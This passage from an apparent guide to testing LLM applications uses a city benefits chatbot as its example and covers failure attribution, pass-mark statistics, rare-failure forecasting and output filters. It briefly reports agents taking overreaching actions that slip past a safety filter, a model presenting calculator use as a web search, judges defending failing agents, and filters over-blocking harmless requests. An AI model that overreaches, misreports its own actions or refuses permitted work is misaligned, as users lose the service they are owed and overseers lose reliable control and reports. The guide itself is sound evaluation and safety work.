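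For filters, IMDA recommends collecting both the harmful content they missed and the harmless content they blocked. Many filters give each text a score and block it above a certain level. If a harmful reply scored just below that level, the firm may only need to lower the level. If the score was close to zero, the filter does not detect that kind of content, and the firm probably needs a different or additional filter. Simple rules fail differently; for example, a rule that removes any nine-digit number to protect identity numbers might also remove the office's telephone number.

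To test the system prompt, the team runs the same questions with and without it. If the model reveals more personal data with the prompt than without it, IMDA says the prompt may need a complete redesign. If the prompt helps only a little, adding examples of the data to protect may improve it. If the model starts refusing ordinary questions, the instructions are probably too strict.

IMDA warns that changing the prompt to fix one kind of failure can cause another. An instruction to "quote only the latest income limit" might correct the rent answer but cause a wrong answer about an appeal over last year's claim, where the old limit applies. The firm should include the original failure when it reruns its old tests, so that it notices if a later change brings the problem back.

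### Grouping failures

A single wrong limit might be an oddity, but 30 wrong answers about figures that changed in July would point to one cause. The simplest way to look for groups of related failures is to break down the results by topic, language or type of user. IMDA describes a manufacturer's internal chatbot whose guardrails worked in English but failed in Chinese, a difference that an overall score would have hidden. Someone then has to read the failures, because two wrong answers on the same topic can have different causes.

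People often disagree about the cause of a failure. *Repair or Resample?* (2026), a study of debugging in multi-agent systems, had three annotators independently label 536 failures and a fourth review their work. An annotator counted as fully supporting the final label only if their own label matched it on every category and on the exact location of the fault. By this strict standard, all three supported the final label in only 35% of cases, and none did in 19%. Even allowing for the strictness, a team should not assume that one engineer's label is conclusive.

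Language models can do the first round of labelling, with mixed results. In tests of *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026), a tool for labelling traces step by step, two models agreed on 91% of labels, or 0.82 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In *BenchTrace* (2026), agreement between two models on the type of failure was only 0.23 to 0.64, depending on the task. The difference may come from the tasks or the categories, and two models can also agree on a wrong label.

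Models miss faults as well. *MASIF* (2026) had two people check 45 traces that an automated judge had already examined. They found 21 more faults, but each found some that the other missed, and they independently agreed on only five. The benefits office could sensibly have a model propose groups and two people check a sample from each, including some traces that the model marked as free of faults.

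### Systems with many steps or several agents

Version A follows much the same path for every question. Version B is harder to diagnose because the model requests tools as it goes, and each step builds on earlier ones. If the model reads an applicant's annual income as monthly at step two, the mistake may not become obvious until it recommends refusal at step nine.

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues studied systems in which several agents share a task. They identified 14 kinds of failure and used them to classify the failures in 1,642 traces. Problems with the system's design, such as unclear roles, accounted for 44.2% of failures. Another 32.3% came from poor coordination between agents, such as withholding information or ignoring what another agent reported. The remaining 23.5% were failures to check the work properly.

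Two design changes to these agent systems raised success rates by 9.4 and 15.6 percentage points. A team whose agents keep failing should therefore check its instructions and workflow before paying for a better model. These figures come from older models doing research tasks, so they are a poor guide to what would go wrong in a benefits office.

Reading a long trace is slow, so researchers have tried asking a language model to name the step that caused the failure. They first have to define "cause". *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls a step decisive if correcting it would have made the run succeed, and attributes the failure to the earliest such step. Chen and colleagues make an exception when a later part of the system was responsible for catching the mistake.

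Suppose Version B has a step that should check the income figure against the original record, but it misses the error from the second step. The second step is the cause of the failure under the first definition, while the check is the cause under Chen and colleagues' definition. The firm would want to repair both, but a model that named either one could be marked wrong, depending on the definition used. Even experts using the same definition disagreed somewhat in Chen and colleagues' first round of labelling, where agreement was 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the step.

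Zhang, Yin and colleagues ran the first of these experiments and released a collection of failures called Who&When (*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, 2025). Zheng, Wu and colleagues later tested newer models on the same collection, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 (*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, 2026).

| Experiment | Right agent | Right step |
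|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Yin and colleagues, best results in 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues, full trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, full trace and the ability to rerun the system | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Zheng and colleagues, five recent models, short traces | 57–67% | 43–52% |
| Zheng and colleagues, five recent models, long traces | 57–82% | 25–39% |

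Chen and colleagues used a different set of failures, so their rows are not directly comparable with the others. Within their experiment, the full trace nearly doubled the share of steps that the model identified correctly, which is good evidence for recording inputs as well as outputs. The models in these three rows had the correct answer to the task. When they did not have it, step accuracy with the full trace fell from 30.3% to 26.1%.

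The newer models are much better than the 2025 results and far better than guessing. Random guessing would be right about 11% of the time on the short traces, which average 9 steps, and 3% on the long ones, which average 29. But the best of the newer models still named the wrong step in about half of the short traces and three-fifths of the long ones. The ranking of the models means little because, judging by the percentages, the test appears to have included only 28 long traces, so the gap between 25% and 39% is just four traces. Even newer models may do better.

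Other methods give the model more help. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* describes one in which a language model writes rules that a correct run should obey, and the system checks every step against them before a judge sees the results. For Version B, one rule could be that monthly income must equal annual income divided by 12. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) covers another method, which changes something partway through the run and lets the system continue. The firm could correct the income figure at the second step in a test copy. If Version B then recommends approval, the firm has strong evidence that the income error caused the failure, whichever step the model had blamed. At current accuracy, a model's answer is mainly useful for deciding where to start reading.

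### When the fault is on the provider's side

All of these methods depend on the firm being able to inspect the part of the system where the fault lies. In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's own infrastructure made some of its Claude models give worse answers. The company explained them in *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September.

The first fault began on 5 August and sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. It initially affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users got many bad answers in a row while others noticed nothing.

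The second fault began on 25 August. A wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so a few people who wrote in English received replies containing Thai or Chinese characters.

The third was a bug in the software that translates Anthropic's code for one type of chip. It sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. A temporary fix from December 2024 had masked the bug until engineers removed the fix. The bug's effects depended on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were on, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

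Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and small trial releases didn't detect the decline that users were reporting. One reason was that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a damaged answer could still pass. The company also relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. If a model normally passes 90% of a 1,000-question test, a fault affecting 0.8% of requests would reach about eight questions. Even if the model failed all eight, its score would fall by less than one point, and choosing a different 1,000 questions could easily change the score by as much.

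The three faults also overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, so user reports looked contradictory. Anthropic did not immediately connect the surge in complaints on 29 August with that day's traffic change. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations, which it planned to run continuously on the systems that serve customers.

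A firm renting one of these models would have had more trouble finding the cause. Its trace would have contained the right question, leaflet and settings, followed by a bad reply. That pattern counts as a misread passage in the table for the income limit, so the firm might have spent a week rewriting a sound system prompt.

Through a supplier's interface, the firm can see the text it sends, the settings it chooses and the reply. It usually cannot see:

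- which server or type of chip handled the request
- the software that picked each token
- changes to the provider's infrastructure, or to the model itself if the version name stays the same
- the model's internal numbers while it produced the answer

The firm can still collect evidence from outside by saving the complete inputs for a fixed set of questions and sending them again when answers seem to get worse. If inputs that used to work now fail repeatedly, and the firm has changed nothing, the provider is the most likely source of the fault. Sending the same inputs through another company's cloud service can also help. In the Anthropic case, two of the three faults did not affect other companies' platforms, and the misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's. At rates that low, the firm would need thousands of requests to notice a difference.

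The exact time, the model version and examples of bad replies would give the provider something to investigate. Anthropic says specific reports from users helped it isolate the faults. It also says it doesn't usually publish this much technical detail, so a customer may never learn why its application performed badly for a month. A city that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can inspect much more, but it must find and fix such faults itself.

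### Asking the model why

A model's explanation of its answer may not reflect how it produced that answer. Asking the chatbot why it gave the wrong income limit of €1,900 would be the quickest way to investigate, but a reply such as "I relied on the 2025 rent leaflet" could be right or wrong. The model also has no access to information about the rest of the application, so its explanation cannot account for a leaflet missing from the knowledge base or a filter that changes the reply afterwards.

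Zheng and colleagues trained probes, which are simple statistical models, to find the failing step from the internal numbers of small open-weight models. On short traces, the probe for one such model, Qwen 7B, found the right step 47.6% of the time, while the best of three ways of asking the model directly found it 14.3% of the time. This is some indirect evidence that the model's internal numbers contain information about the failure that its answers leave out.

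Part of that gap may exist because the probes were trained on labelled examples and the models were not. The models were also diagnosing failures in other systems' traces, which is different from explaining their own answers. A firm that rents its model could not use a probe.

*Verifying the Verifiers* tested how well models judge whether a task failed because of the agent or because of a defect in the task itself. The best judge, which could run code and examine error logs, had an agreement with people of 0.833 on the same scale as before. Weaker models too often attributed the failure to the task and produced plausible defences of the agent. A chatbot's account of its own mistake could also be plausible but wrong.

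An explanation is still useful if it gives developers something to test. If the chatbot attributes its answer to the 2025 leaflet, the firm can remove that leaflet from a test copy and ask the resident's question another 20 times. If the answer is still €1,900, the old figure is coming from somewhere else.

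## Setting a pass mark and knowing how much testing supports it

Suppose Version A correctly answers all 300 questions that the caseworkers wrote. A chatbot that fails in one conversation in a hundred would still have about a 5% chance of getting the same perfect result, and with 20,000 conversations a month, it would fail about 200 times. The benefits office therefore has to decide how often it can tolerate each kind of failure, and how many tests it needs to conclude that the chatbot fails less often than that.

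### Thresholds and hard gates

IMDA recommends setting a separate threshold for each shortlisted risk before testing. A team may change a threshold afterwards if it has evidence and documents the change. It might raise the threshold because failures were worse than expected, or lower it because another safeguard catches the errors.

That flexibility is sensible but easy to abuse, since a team that wants to launch can usually find some safeguard to cite. The office could require someone outside the project to approve any reduction in the threshold, and record the original beside the new one.

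IMDA reserves hard gates for severe or irreversible harm, such as illegal content or bad responses about self-harm. Passing one means the developer has fixed the known cases, but the application may still fail in unusual ones. The law may also set an absolute figure, and IMDA gives the example of a rule that fraud detection must be 95% accurate.

A team can make a hard gate easier to pass by running fewer tests. If Version A mishandles one crisis message in every hundred, it has an 82% chance of passing all of 20 tests but only a 5% chance of passing all of 300. The office should therefore set the number and type of tests when it sets the gate.

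### Where Litmus's 95% comes from

Some standards set fixed pass marks, such as China's standard for generative AI services. Litmus, the testing service that grew out of GovTech's chatbot pilot, has a default threshold of 95% safe responses, which agencies can adjust. GovTech's *Litmus* web page labels the service a proof of concept.

IMDA explains the default threshold as a realistic balance. Most users mean no harm, so an application should resist casual attempts to derail it. A few users are skilled and motivated, so the tests should also include some sophisticated attacks. Perhaps no application can resist every highly creative attack, so the threshold has to allow some failures. Hard gates still apply, and a single reply that could mislead citizens requires investigation whatever the overall score.

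This explains why the threshold is below 100%, but not why it is 95% rather than 93% or 98%. On Litmus's 1,600 prompts, a 95% threshold allows 80 unsafe replies. A benefits office might tolerate 80 mild insults but would not accept 80 sets of instructions for forging a payslip.

Chance also affects test scores, so an application whose true score is exactly 95% will meet a 95% threshold about half the time. To be 95% confident that the true score is above 95%, a team needs a measured score of about 96% on 1,600 independent prompts, or 98% on 200. A team with a small test set should therefore require a higher score.

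### Comparing the application with something else

When no absolute figure is available, IMDA suggests comparing the application with people, similar products, the base model or the previous version, though each comparison can mislead in a different way.

For an application that takes over a person's work, IMDA considers it reasonable to expect at least the same standard as that person's. For a fair comparison, staff and chatbot should answer the same questions using the same leaflets, and the markers shouldn't know whether an answer came from a person or the chatbot. The staff should also be the ones residents would otherwise reach. If most callers get a temporary worker, testing against the office's best caseworker would set the standard too high, but testing against a temporary worker on their first day would set it too low. For Version B, the office should compare officials working alone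 with officials who see the recommendation, because that is the change applicants will experience.

A person and a model with equal scores can make different mistakes. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, estimated how difficult benchmark questions were for 22 models. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, these estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty levels that the question writers had assigned to a set of science questions. People and models may find different questions hard, although the writers' labels could also be wrong. A model's mistake may also affect more people. A caseworker who misreads a deadline misinforms the residents they speak to that day, while a chatbot with the wrong deadline may give it to everyone who asks until somebody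 notices.

Similar products are a weaker standard because they might all be bad. Current leaderboards mostly rank models rather than applications. GovTech's *Responsible AI Bench*, for example, tests models with 50 hostile prompts across several Singaporean settings, such as a physics tutor. A model that refuses 88% of the prompts ranks in the top third, while one that refuses 84%, or two fewer prompts, ranks in the bottom third.

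The base model is a good comparison for hostile prompts, because it can show whether the documents, instructions or fine-tuning have weakened the safeguards. It is almost useless for questions about benefits. The base model lacks the information in the city's July leaflet, so an application could easily do better and still be wrong far too often.

Comparing a release with the previous version helps catch declines, but matching a weak predecessor is little evidence that the release is safe enough. If the old chatbot gave wrong answers in 10% of conversations and the new one does in 9%, the new one is better but still misinforms 1,800 residents a month. Small declines can also accumulate. If each release scores half a point lower than the last, the team may dismiss every decline as chance and lose five points over ten releases. The office can prevent this by keeping a fixed minimum score and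 comparing each release with the best earlier one. It should also check individual questions, because a release that fixes 20 answers and breaks 20 others gets the same score as before.

A first release has no earlier version to compare it with. IMDA suggests a quick sample test for new kinds of application, and Goh and colleagues suggest using initial results as a baseline for improvement. These early results show what the application can currently achieve, which may not be acceptable. The team should keep the trial questions out of the final test. Otherwise, it will have set the pass mark after seeing some of the answers.

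The office can also set the pass mark by working backwards from the consequences. Suppose its staff could find and correct about 20 wrong answers a month before anyone lost money. Out of 20,000 conversations, that is one in 1,000. The figure is debatable, but the office can explain it to a resident.

### What a clean result supports

Suppose each conversation has the same probability *p* of failing, and one test result doesn't affect another. The probability that *n* tests all pass is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this probability to 5% and solve for *p*:

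(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

This "rule of three" is familiar from medicine. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers, recommends it for trials with more than 30 participants in which nobody had a particular side effect. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule was first discussed in the medical literature in 1975, and drug regulators now require companies to use it.

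| Independent tests, all passed | Failure rate could still be as high as | Failures in 20,000 monthly conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 2,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 200 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2 |

The figures in the second column are upper bounds, and the true rate may be much lower. But to show that Version A gives a dangerous answer in fewer than one conversation in 10,000, the office needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. A caseworker who spent a minute on each answer would need 500 hours to read them all. An automated judge would be faster, but if it caught only 80% of failures, every bound in the table would rise by a quarter.

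*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives a more exact figure of 299 clean prompts for a 1% failure rate. It also calculates how strongly a clean result favors a lower failure rate over a higher one. A run of 138 clean prompts is twice as likely at a true failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%, and a run of 458 is ten times as likely. The paper presents this as good news because ordinary benchmarks are large enough to provide real evidence about failures this common. But the number of prompts needed grows in proportion as failures become rarer, so equally strong evidence about a rate of one in 10,000 requires about a hundred times as many.

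One failure in 300 tests raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%, and the team would need about 470 tests in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1%. If developers fix the fault instead, the earlier results apply to the old version of the application. Strictly, the team should then start counting again, with new questions, because the developers have seen the old ones.

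Good applications can fail too. A chatbot with a true failure rate of one in 1,000 has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300 tests. The office should decide before testing how it will respond to a failure. Otherwise, after the first unlucky result, someone will be tempted to repeat the test until the chatbot passes.

### Tests that resemble real use

The rule of three applies only to the kind of question in the test. Reliability engineers call the mix of tasks a system is given in practice its operational profile. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the probability of completing a given number of tasks drawn from this profile without failure.

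For example, suppose 60% of residents' questions are about rent, 10% are about appeals and 30% are about other matters. Version A fails on 0.5% of the rent questions, 4% of the appeals questions and 1% of the rest. Its overall failure rate is 0.3% + 0.4% + 0.3%, or 1%. A test with equal numbers of the three types would give 1.8%, and a test that left out appeals would give 0.7%. The office can include extra appeals questions to better estimate the failure rate on appeals, provided it then weights the results for each type by how often residents ask about it. Its telephone records and old emails are probably the best guide to those proportions before launch.

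A score on hostile prompts is an even worse estimate of the incident rate, because the number of unsafe replies also depends on how often residents attack the application. If Version A replies safely to 95% of hostile prompts, one attack in every 1,000 conversations would mean 20 attacks and about one unsafe reply a month. One attack in every 20 conversations would mean 1,000 attacks and 50 unsafe replies. These counts exclude wrong answers to honest questions.

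Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested whether OpenAI's sets of hostile prompts, which had made earlier models misbehave, predicted how new models would behave in real use. They looked at 13 cases in which the real rate of some misbehaviour changed at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next. The hostile prompts correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in seven cases, hardly better than chance, while replaying ordinary conversations with the new model did so in 12. Hostile prompts are still necessary for finding weaknesses, but a better score on them is poor evidence that users will see fewer failures.

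### Repeated runs and related prompts

The 300 tests also have to be independent. If the team asks 30 questions ten times each, it has 300 results but may have learned little more than 30 would have told it. Survey statisticians estimate the effective sample size like this:

effective sample = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

Here *m* is the number of results for each question, and ρ measures how alike those results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ten runs of each question and a ρ of 0.5, the 300 results are equivalent to about 55 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 5.5%. If every run of a question gives the same result, the 300 results are equivalent to 30 independent ones, and the bound is 10%.

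Related prompts cause the same problem. GovTech's 33,600 harder prompts are 21 variations on each of 1,600 basic ones. If ρ were 0.5 here too, they would provide about as much information as 3,000 independent prompts. That is still a large test, but a margin of error that treated all 33,600 as independent would be far too narrow.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) show in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that failures can cluster on particular inputs. They turned school mathematics problems into templates, with about 100,000 versions of each, and tested three small models. They asked each question several times and took the most common answer, which removes many random slips. In a problem about juggling, 82% of one model's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. A test that never used 2/7 would have missed most of those failures, however many times the testers repeated the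 other questions.

To analyse such results more carefully, Keller and colleagues distinguish accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The office cares about the second, because residents won't ask exactly what the caseworkers wrote. It is also less certain, since another set of questions might have been harder. A clear difference between two models on a benchmark may therefore not be good evidence that they would differ on similar questions.

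The statistical models they recommend, called generalised linear mixed models, treat each result as depending on the system's ability, the question's difficulty and chance. This approach often gives a more precise estimate but relies on more assumptions. It also separates variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. NIST gives the example of two tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about a table of penguins, the models were fairly consistent on each question and varied more from one question to another. On logic problems, they varied more between repeated answers to the same question.

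The benefits office could use a small trial to find out which pattern Version A follows. If the chatbot is consistently right or consistently wrong about each rule, the money is better spent on new questions. If its answers to the same question are sometimes right and sometimes wrong, repeated runs are worth more. In either case, a statistical model can't make up for leaving a type of question out of the test.

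### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Random testing becomes impractical when failures are very rare. Kim and colleagues calculate that measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within about a tenth of its value takes ten million runs. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn more from each test.

Kim and colleagues' own method concentrates testing on the inputs most likely to cause failures. It starts by filling a template with random values, then gradually increases how often it samples the values that appear in failures. To recover the ordinary failure rate, it reduces the weight of each failure in proportion. If it samples a value ten times as often as random testing would, each failure with that value counts as a tenth. In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer runs than random testing for the same precision.

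The method also distinguished between two models that were both more than 99.9% accurate on one template. Their failure rates were 0.025% and 0.061%, or about five and 12 failures a month if the office has 20,000 conversations a month. The software firm could try this on Version A by writing templates with different incomes, rents and household sizes, since an ordinary program can calculate the right answers. But the researchers left out combinations of model and template with too few failures to check, so the method is untested in those cases, which may be where the office needs it most.

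Near misses contain information too. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used them in roughly these steps:

1. For each test prompt, estimate the probability that the model will produce the harmful output, even if it has never done so. This may be 1% for one prompt and one in a million for another.
2. Take the ten prompts with the highest probabilities.
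3. Convert each probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), and plot it against the logarithm of how rare a score at least that high is among the prompts.
4. Fit a straight line and extend it to find the worst prompt to expect among, say, 100,000.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers also use to estimate the worst flood in a century from shorter records. The method's forecasts for the worst prompt in deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, based on tests of 100 to 1,000, were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time. The method is therefore useful for deciding whether a danger deserves attention, but too rough for checking a threshold of one in 10,000.

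The forecasts also assume that test prompts resemble real ones. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that the forecasts will tend to be too low if users send a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. A resident's question about a dead parent's unpaid claim might be such an input.

Some methods need access to the model's internals. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied models that developers had fine-tuned to fail less often. One was fine-tuned to write safer code for comparing secret tokens, but 2,000 attempts typically produced no failures either before or after the fine-tuning, so the test could not show whether it had helped.

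Their method compares the two models' probabilities for each token and shifts them in the opposite direction to the fine-tuning until failures become common. It measures the failure rate there and extrapolates back to the real model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct testing, and the method worked for failure rates down to about one in 100,000 with around 1,000 labelled outputs. It needs the full token probabilities from both versions, so a firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model could use it, but one that rents a model usually couldn't. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes another method with a similar limitation, because the tester must build an unsafe version of the model.

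Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, describe a method that needs only prompts and replies, which seems to suit the city better. They generate random prompts, keep those with the most extreme replies, and create variations whose replies are at least as extreme. If each of three rounds keeps one prompt in ten, the final group represents one in 1,000 of the original prompts. They used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produce extremely long replies. However, the probabilities apply to artificial strings of tokens, and the researchers warn against reading them as rates in real use. The results might help a firm choose a model that is less likely to run up a large bill, but the city would learn little from them about wrong appeal deadlines.

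A team with a fixed budget can also repeat the prompts that seem most likely to hide a failure, as *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) proposes. This may find more faults to fix, but the results, like those of automated search, don't give a failure rate.

If an application already has users, the most practical test may be to replay their conversations with the new model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company removes identifying details from recent conversations, deletes the old model's last reply and has the new model write another. The company uses the share of bad replies to forecast the failure rate, then can check the forecast after release. Across several releases, the forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, so if the forecast was 15 failures per 100,000 messages,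 the real rate might be ten. The largest errors were around tenfold or more. For one behaviour, in which a model used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search, Williams and colleagues report a forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 and a real rate of 35.2.

For one release, a simpler forecast was nearly as accurate as the simulation. It assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model, and the simulation was closer for only 11 of 20 kinds. The simulation did better where rates had changed substantially. So a city that makes a small change to its chatbot can learn a lot from the old version's failure rate, but it shouldn't rely on that rate when it replaces the model.

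OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The company analysed about 1.3 million conversations, a number Version A would take more than five years to reach. The office could still replay a few thousand questions before each update, if it has permission to use them, and these would be more realistic than any its staff could invent. Before the first release, it could use questions from emails and telephone calls, although people may write differently to a chatbot.

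### Expected harm, and who bears it

A failure rate becomes more useful when a team combines it with the number of conversations and the severity of each failure:

expected harm = conversations × failure rate × average harm per failure

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the first two terms to estimate the number of failures after release. It calls this a first approximation, because real failures may be connected or result from deliberate attacks. The estimate also depends on what counts as a failure. The paper tests a strict definition that includes only harmful replies, a wider one that adds any failure to refuse, and a third that adds gibberish. An office that counted every clumsy reply as a failure would get a much larger number than one that counted only lost benefits.

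The figures below are invented for Version A. The average loss includes residents who check the answer elsewhere and lose nothing.

| Failure | Rate | Cases a month | Average loss | Expected loss a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong opening hours | 1% | 200 | €10 | €2,000 |
| Wrong appeal deadline | 0.05% | 10 | €1,500 | €15,000 |

The wrong deadline is 20 times rarer but does more than seven times as much harm. This also helps the office plan its testing. It can rule out a 1% failure rate for opening hours with 300 tests and no failures, but it needs about 6,000 to rule out a 0.05% rate for deadlines.

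A serious objection to this calculation is that it ignores who suffers the losses. Suppose a tenth of residents write to Version A in a second language, and it fails in 5% of their conversations and 0.5% of everyone else's. The overall failure rate is 0.95%, within a limit of 1%, but 100 of the 190 monthly failures would affect the tenth who write in a second language.

A test of 300 typical questions would include only about 30 in the second language, and there is a 21% chance that the chatbot would answer all of those correctly. The rule of three also applies to subgroups, so after 30 correct answers a failure rate of 10% is still possible for these residents. To show that their rate is below 1%, the office needs about 300 tests in their language, all without a failure. IMDA recommends breaking down results by characteristics such as age, gender and race when testing for bias, but this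 is not very informative when the groups are tiny.

Money is also a poor measure of severity. A loss of €1,500 may be an inconvenience for one household and lead to eviction for another. Those who gain from a chatbot, such as residents who no longer queue and a city that saves on staff, may not be those it harms. If the office subtracts the losses from the savings, a large enough saving could justify almost any injury to a few claimants.

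Refusing to add up harms also has drawbacks. Without estimating how often faults occur and how serious they are, the office can't tell whether to spend the next month fixing errors about deadlines or opening hours. Keeping the chatbot offline may also hurt residents who can't get through by telephone and then miss their deadlines. The office could use expected harm to decide which faults to fix first, while setting a separate maximum failure rate for each group and keeping its hard gates however large the savings.

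## Reducing risk with filters, human review and narrower permissions

Suppose the software firm has repaired every fault it could find, and 2% of Version A's answers are still unsafe, or 400 of the 20,000 it gives each month. The team can add a filter to stop some of them, ask people to check the answers, or restrict what the application can do so that some failures become impossible. All three also have drawbacks for residents or staff, which the team has to weigh against the failures they prevent.

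### What a filter blocks

An input or output filter can be a fixed rule, a classifier or a language model with a written policy. If the firm adds an output filter that catches 80% of unsafe answers and wrongly blocks 3% of good ones, a month looks like this:

| | Unsafe | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 320 | 588 | 908 |
| Delivered | 80 | 19,012 | 19,092 |
| Total | 400 | 19,600 | 20,000 |

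The filter reduces the share of delivered answers that are unsafe from 2% to 0.4%, but almost two-thirds of the answers it blocks are good. It stops 320 unsafe answers and blocks 588 good ones, so it is worth having only if an unsafe answer does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a wrongly blocked one. A wrong appeal deadline easily meets that test. But if the firm later reduces unsafe answers to 0.2%, the same filter will stop 32 of them and block 599 good ones, and an unsafe answer would have to do almost 19 times as much harm to justify it. The office should therefore repeat this calculation whenever the application improves.

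The harm from a wrongly blocked answer depends on what the resident sees instead. A resident who sees only "I can't help with that" may give up, but a phone number and an offer to call back limit the harm to a day's delay.

A 3% rate of wrong blocks is realistic for a purpose-built filter. *PGuard* (2026) reports that several versions of one filter blocked 3.7–5.1% of harmless real-world questions and 2.3–2.8% of harmless replies. General models used as filters can do much worse. In *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning* (2026), one blocked 17–54% of harmless academic and programming tasks, depending on the type, while Qwen3Guard, a purpose-built filter, blocked none. But in *PGuard*, the Qwen3Guard filters blocked more harmless real-world questions than *PGuard*'s own filters did. Published rates depend heavily on the test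 material, so the city should measure wrong blocks on its own residents' questions.

### Choosing how strict to be

A stricter filter usually misses fewer violations but wrongly blocks more safe activity. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) used one filter's saved ratings of agents' actions and changed only the threshold for blocking. The stricter setting cut successful violations from 19.6% to 3.2% but raised wrong blocks from 3.6% to 14.6%. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 filter models and found that their trade-offs varied widely, with some models blocking large amounts of safe content.

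Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a tradeoff in the other direction. A filter checks the riskier actions of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, before they run. A fast first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Anthropic added a slower second stage that rechecks whatever the first flags, which cut wrong blocks to 0.4%. But the share of overreaching actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. The test included only 52 such actions, so 17% is about nine misses. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the filter had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

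Another option is to describe what the application is for and block everything else. Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Guardrail*, describe such a filter at Uber, where a language model compares each message with a list of permitted tasks. They tested the approach on about 2,000 messages for four kinds of assistant, such as a travel agent. A list of forbidden requests caught 87% of attacks but only 15% of requests that were outside the assistant's job. A refined list of permitted tasks caught 97% of attacks and 94% of requests outside the job, and wrongly blocked 3.6% of good messages. These results probably overstate the filter's accuracy, because the same list had determined which messages counted as acceptable. Uber reports a wrongful-block rate below 1% in production.

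Using both lists together cut the share of bad messages that got through from 4.7% to 2.0%, but raised the rate of wrong blocks to 8.2%. Pal and colleagues prefer the permitted list alone because its overall accuracy was higher, but a team that considers a missed attack far worse than an annoyed customer could reasonably use both.

Uber's filter also blocked 92% of messages that combined a permitted request with a forbidden one. Residents using Version A will often write such messages innocently, for example by asking about rent support and a visa together. The office would probably want the chatbot to answer the rent question and refer them elsewhere for the visa.

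Filters also take time and money. Uber wanted 90% of checks to finish within a tenth of a second, but models hosted by other companies couldn't consistently meet that target. The smallest model Uber tried was fast enough but approved only 49–67% of good messages. Ayyamperumal and Ge (2024) wrote in *Current state of LLM Risks and AI Guardrails* that using large models to judge every response is prohibitively expensive.

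A filter also needs the right information. If Version A politely gives last year's income limit, a filter for harmful language won't block the answer. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that no single checkpoint can cover every kind of safety because the relevant facts become available at different times. In their example, a care robot receives a proper request to visit three rooms, but one turns out to be closed for a clinical procedure. Likewise, a check on an official's question to Version B can't reveal that the income record the system later fetches is out of date. Their proposed design includes a layer for physical movement that a chatbot doesn't need, but the point about timing still applies.

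### Why a second filter may add little

If 80 unsafe answers get past one filter, it is natural to add another. The number that remains depends on how the second filter does on those particular answers:

missed by both = missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses

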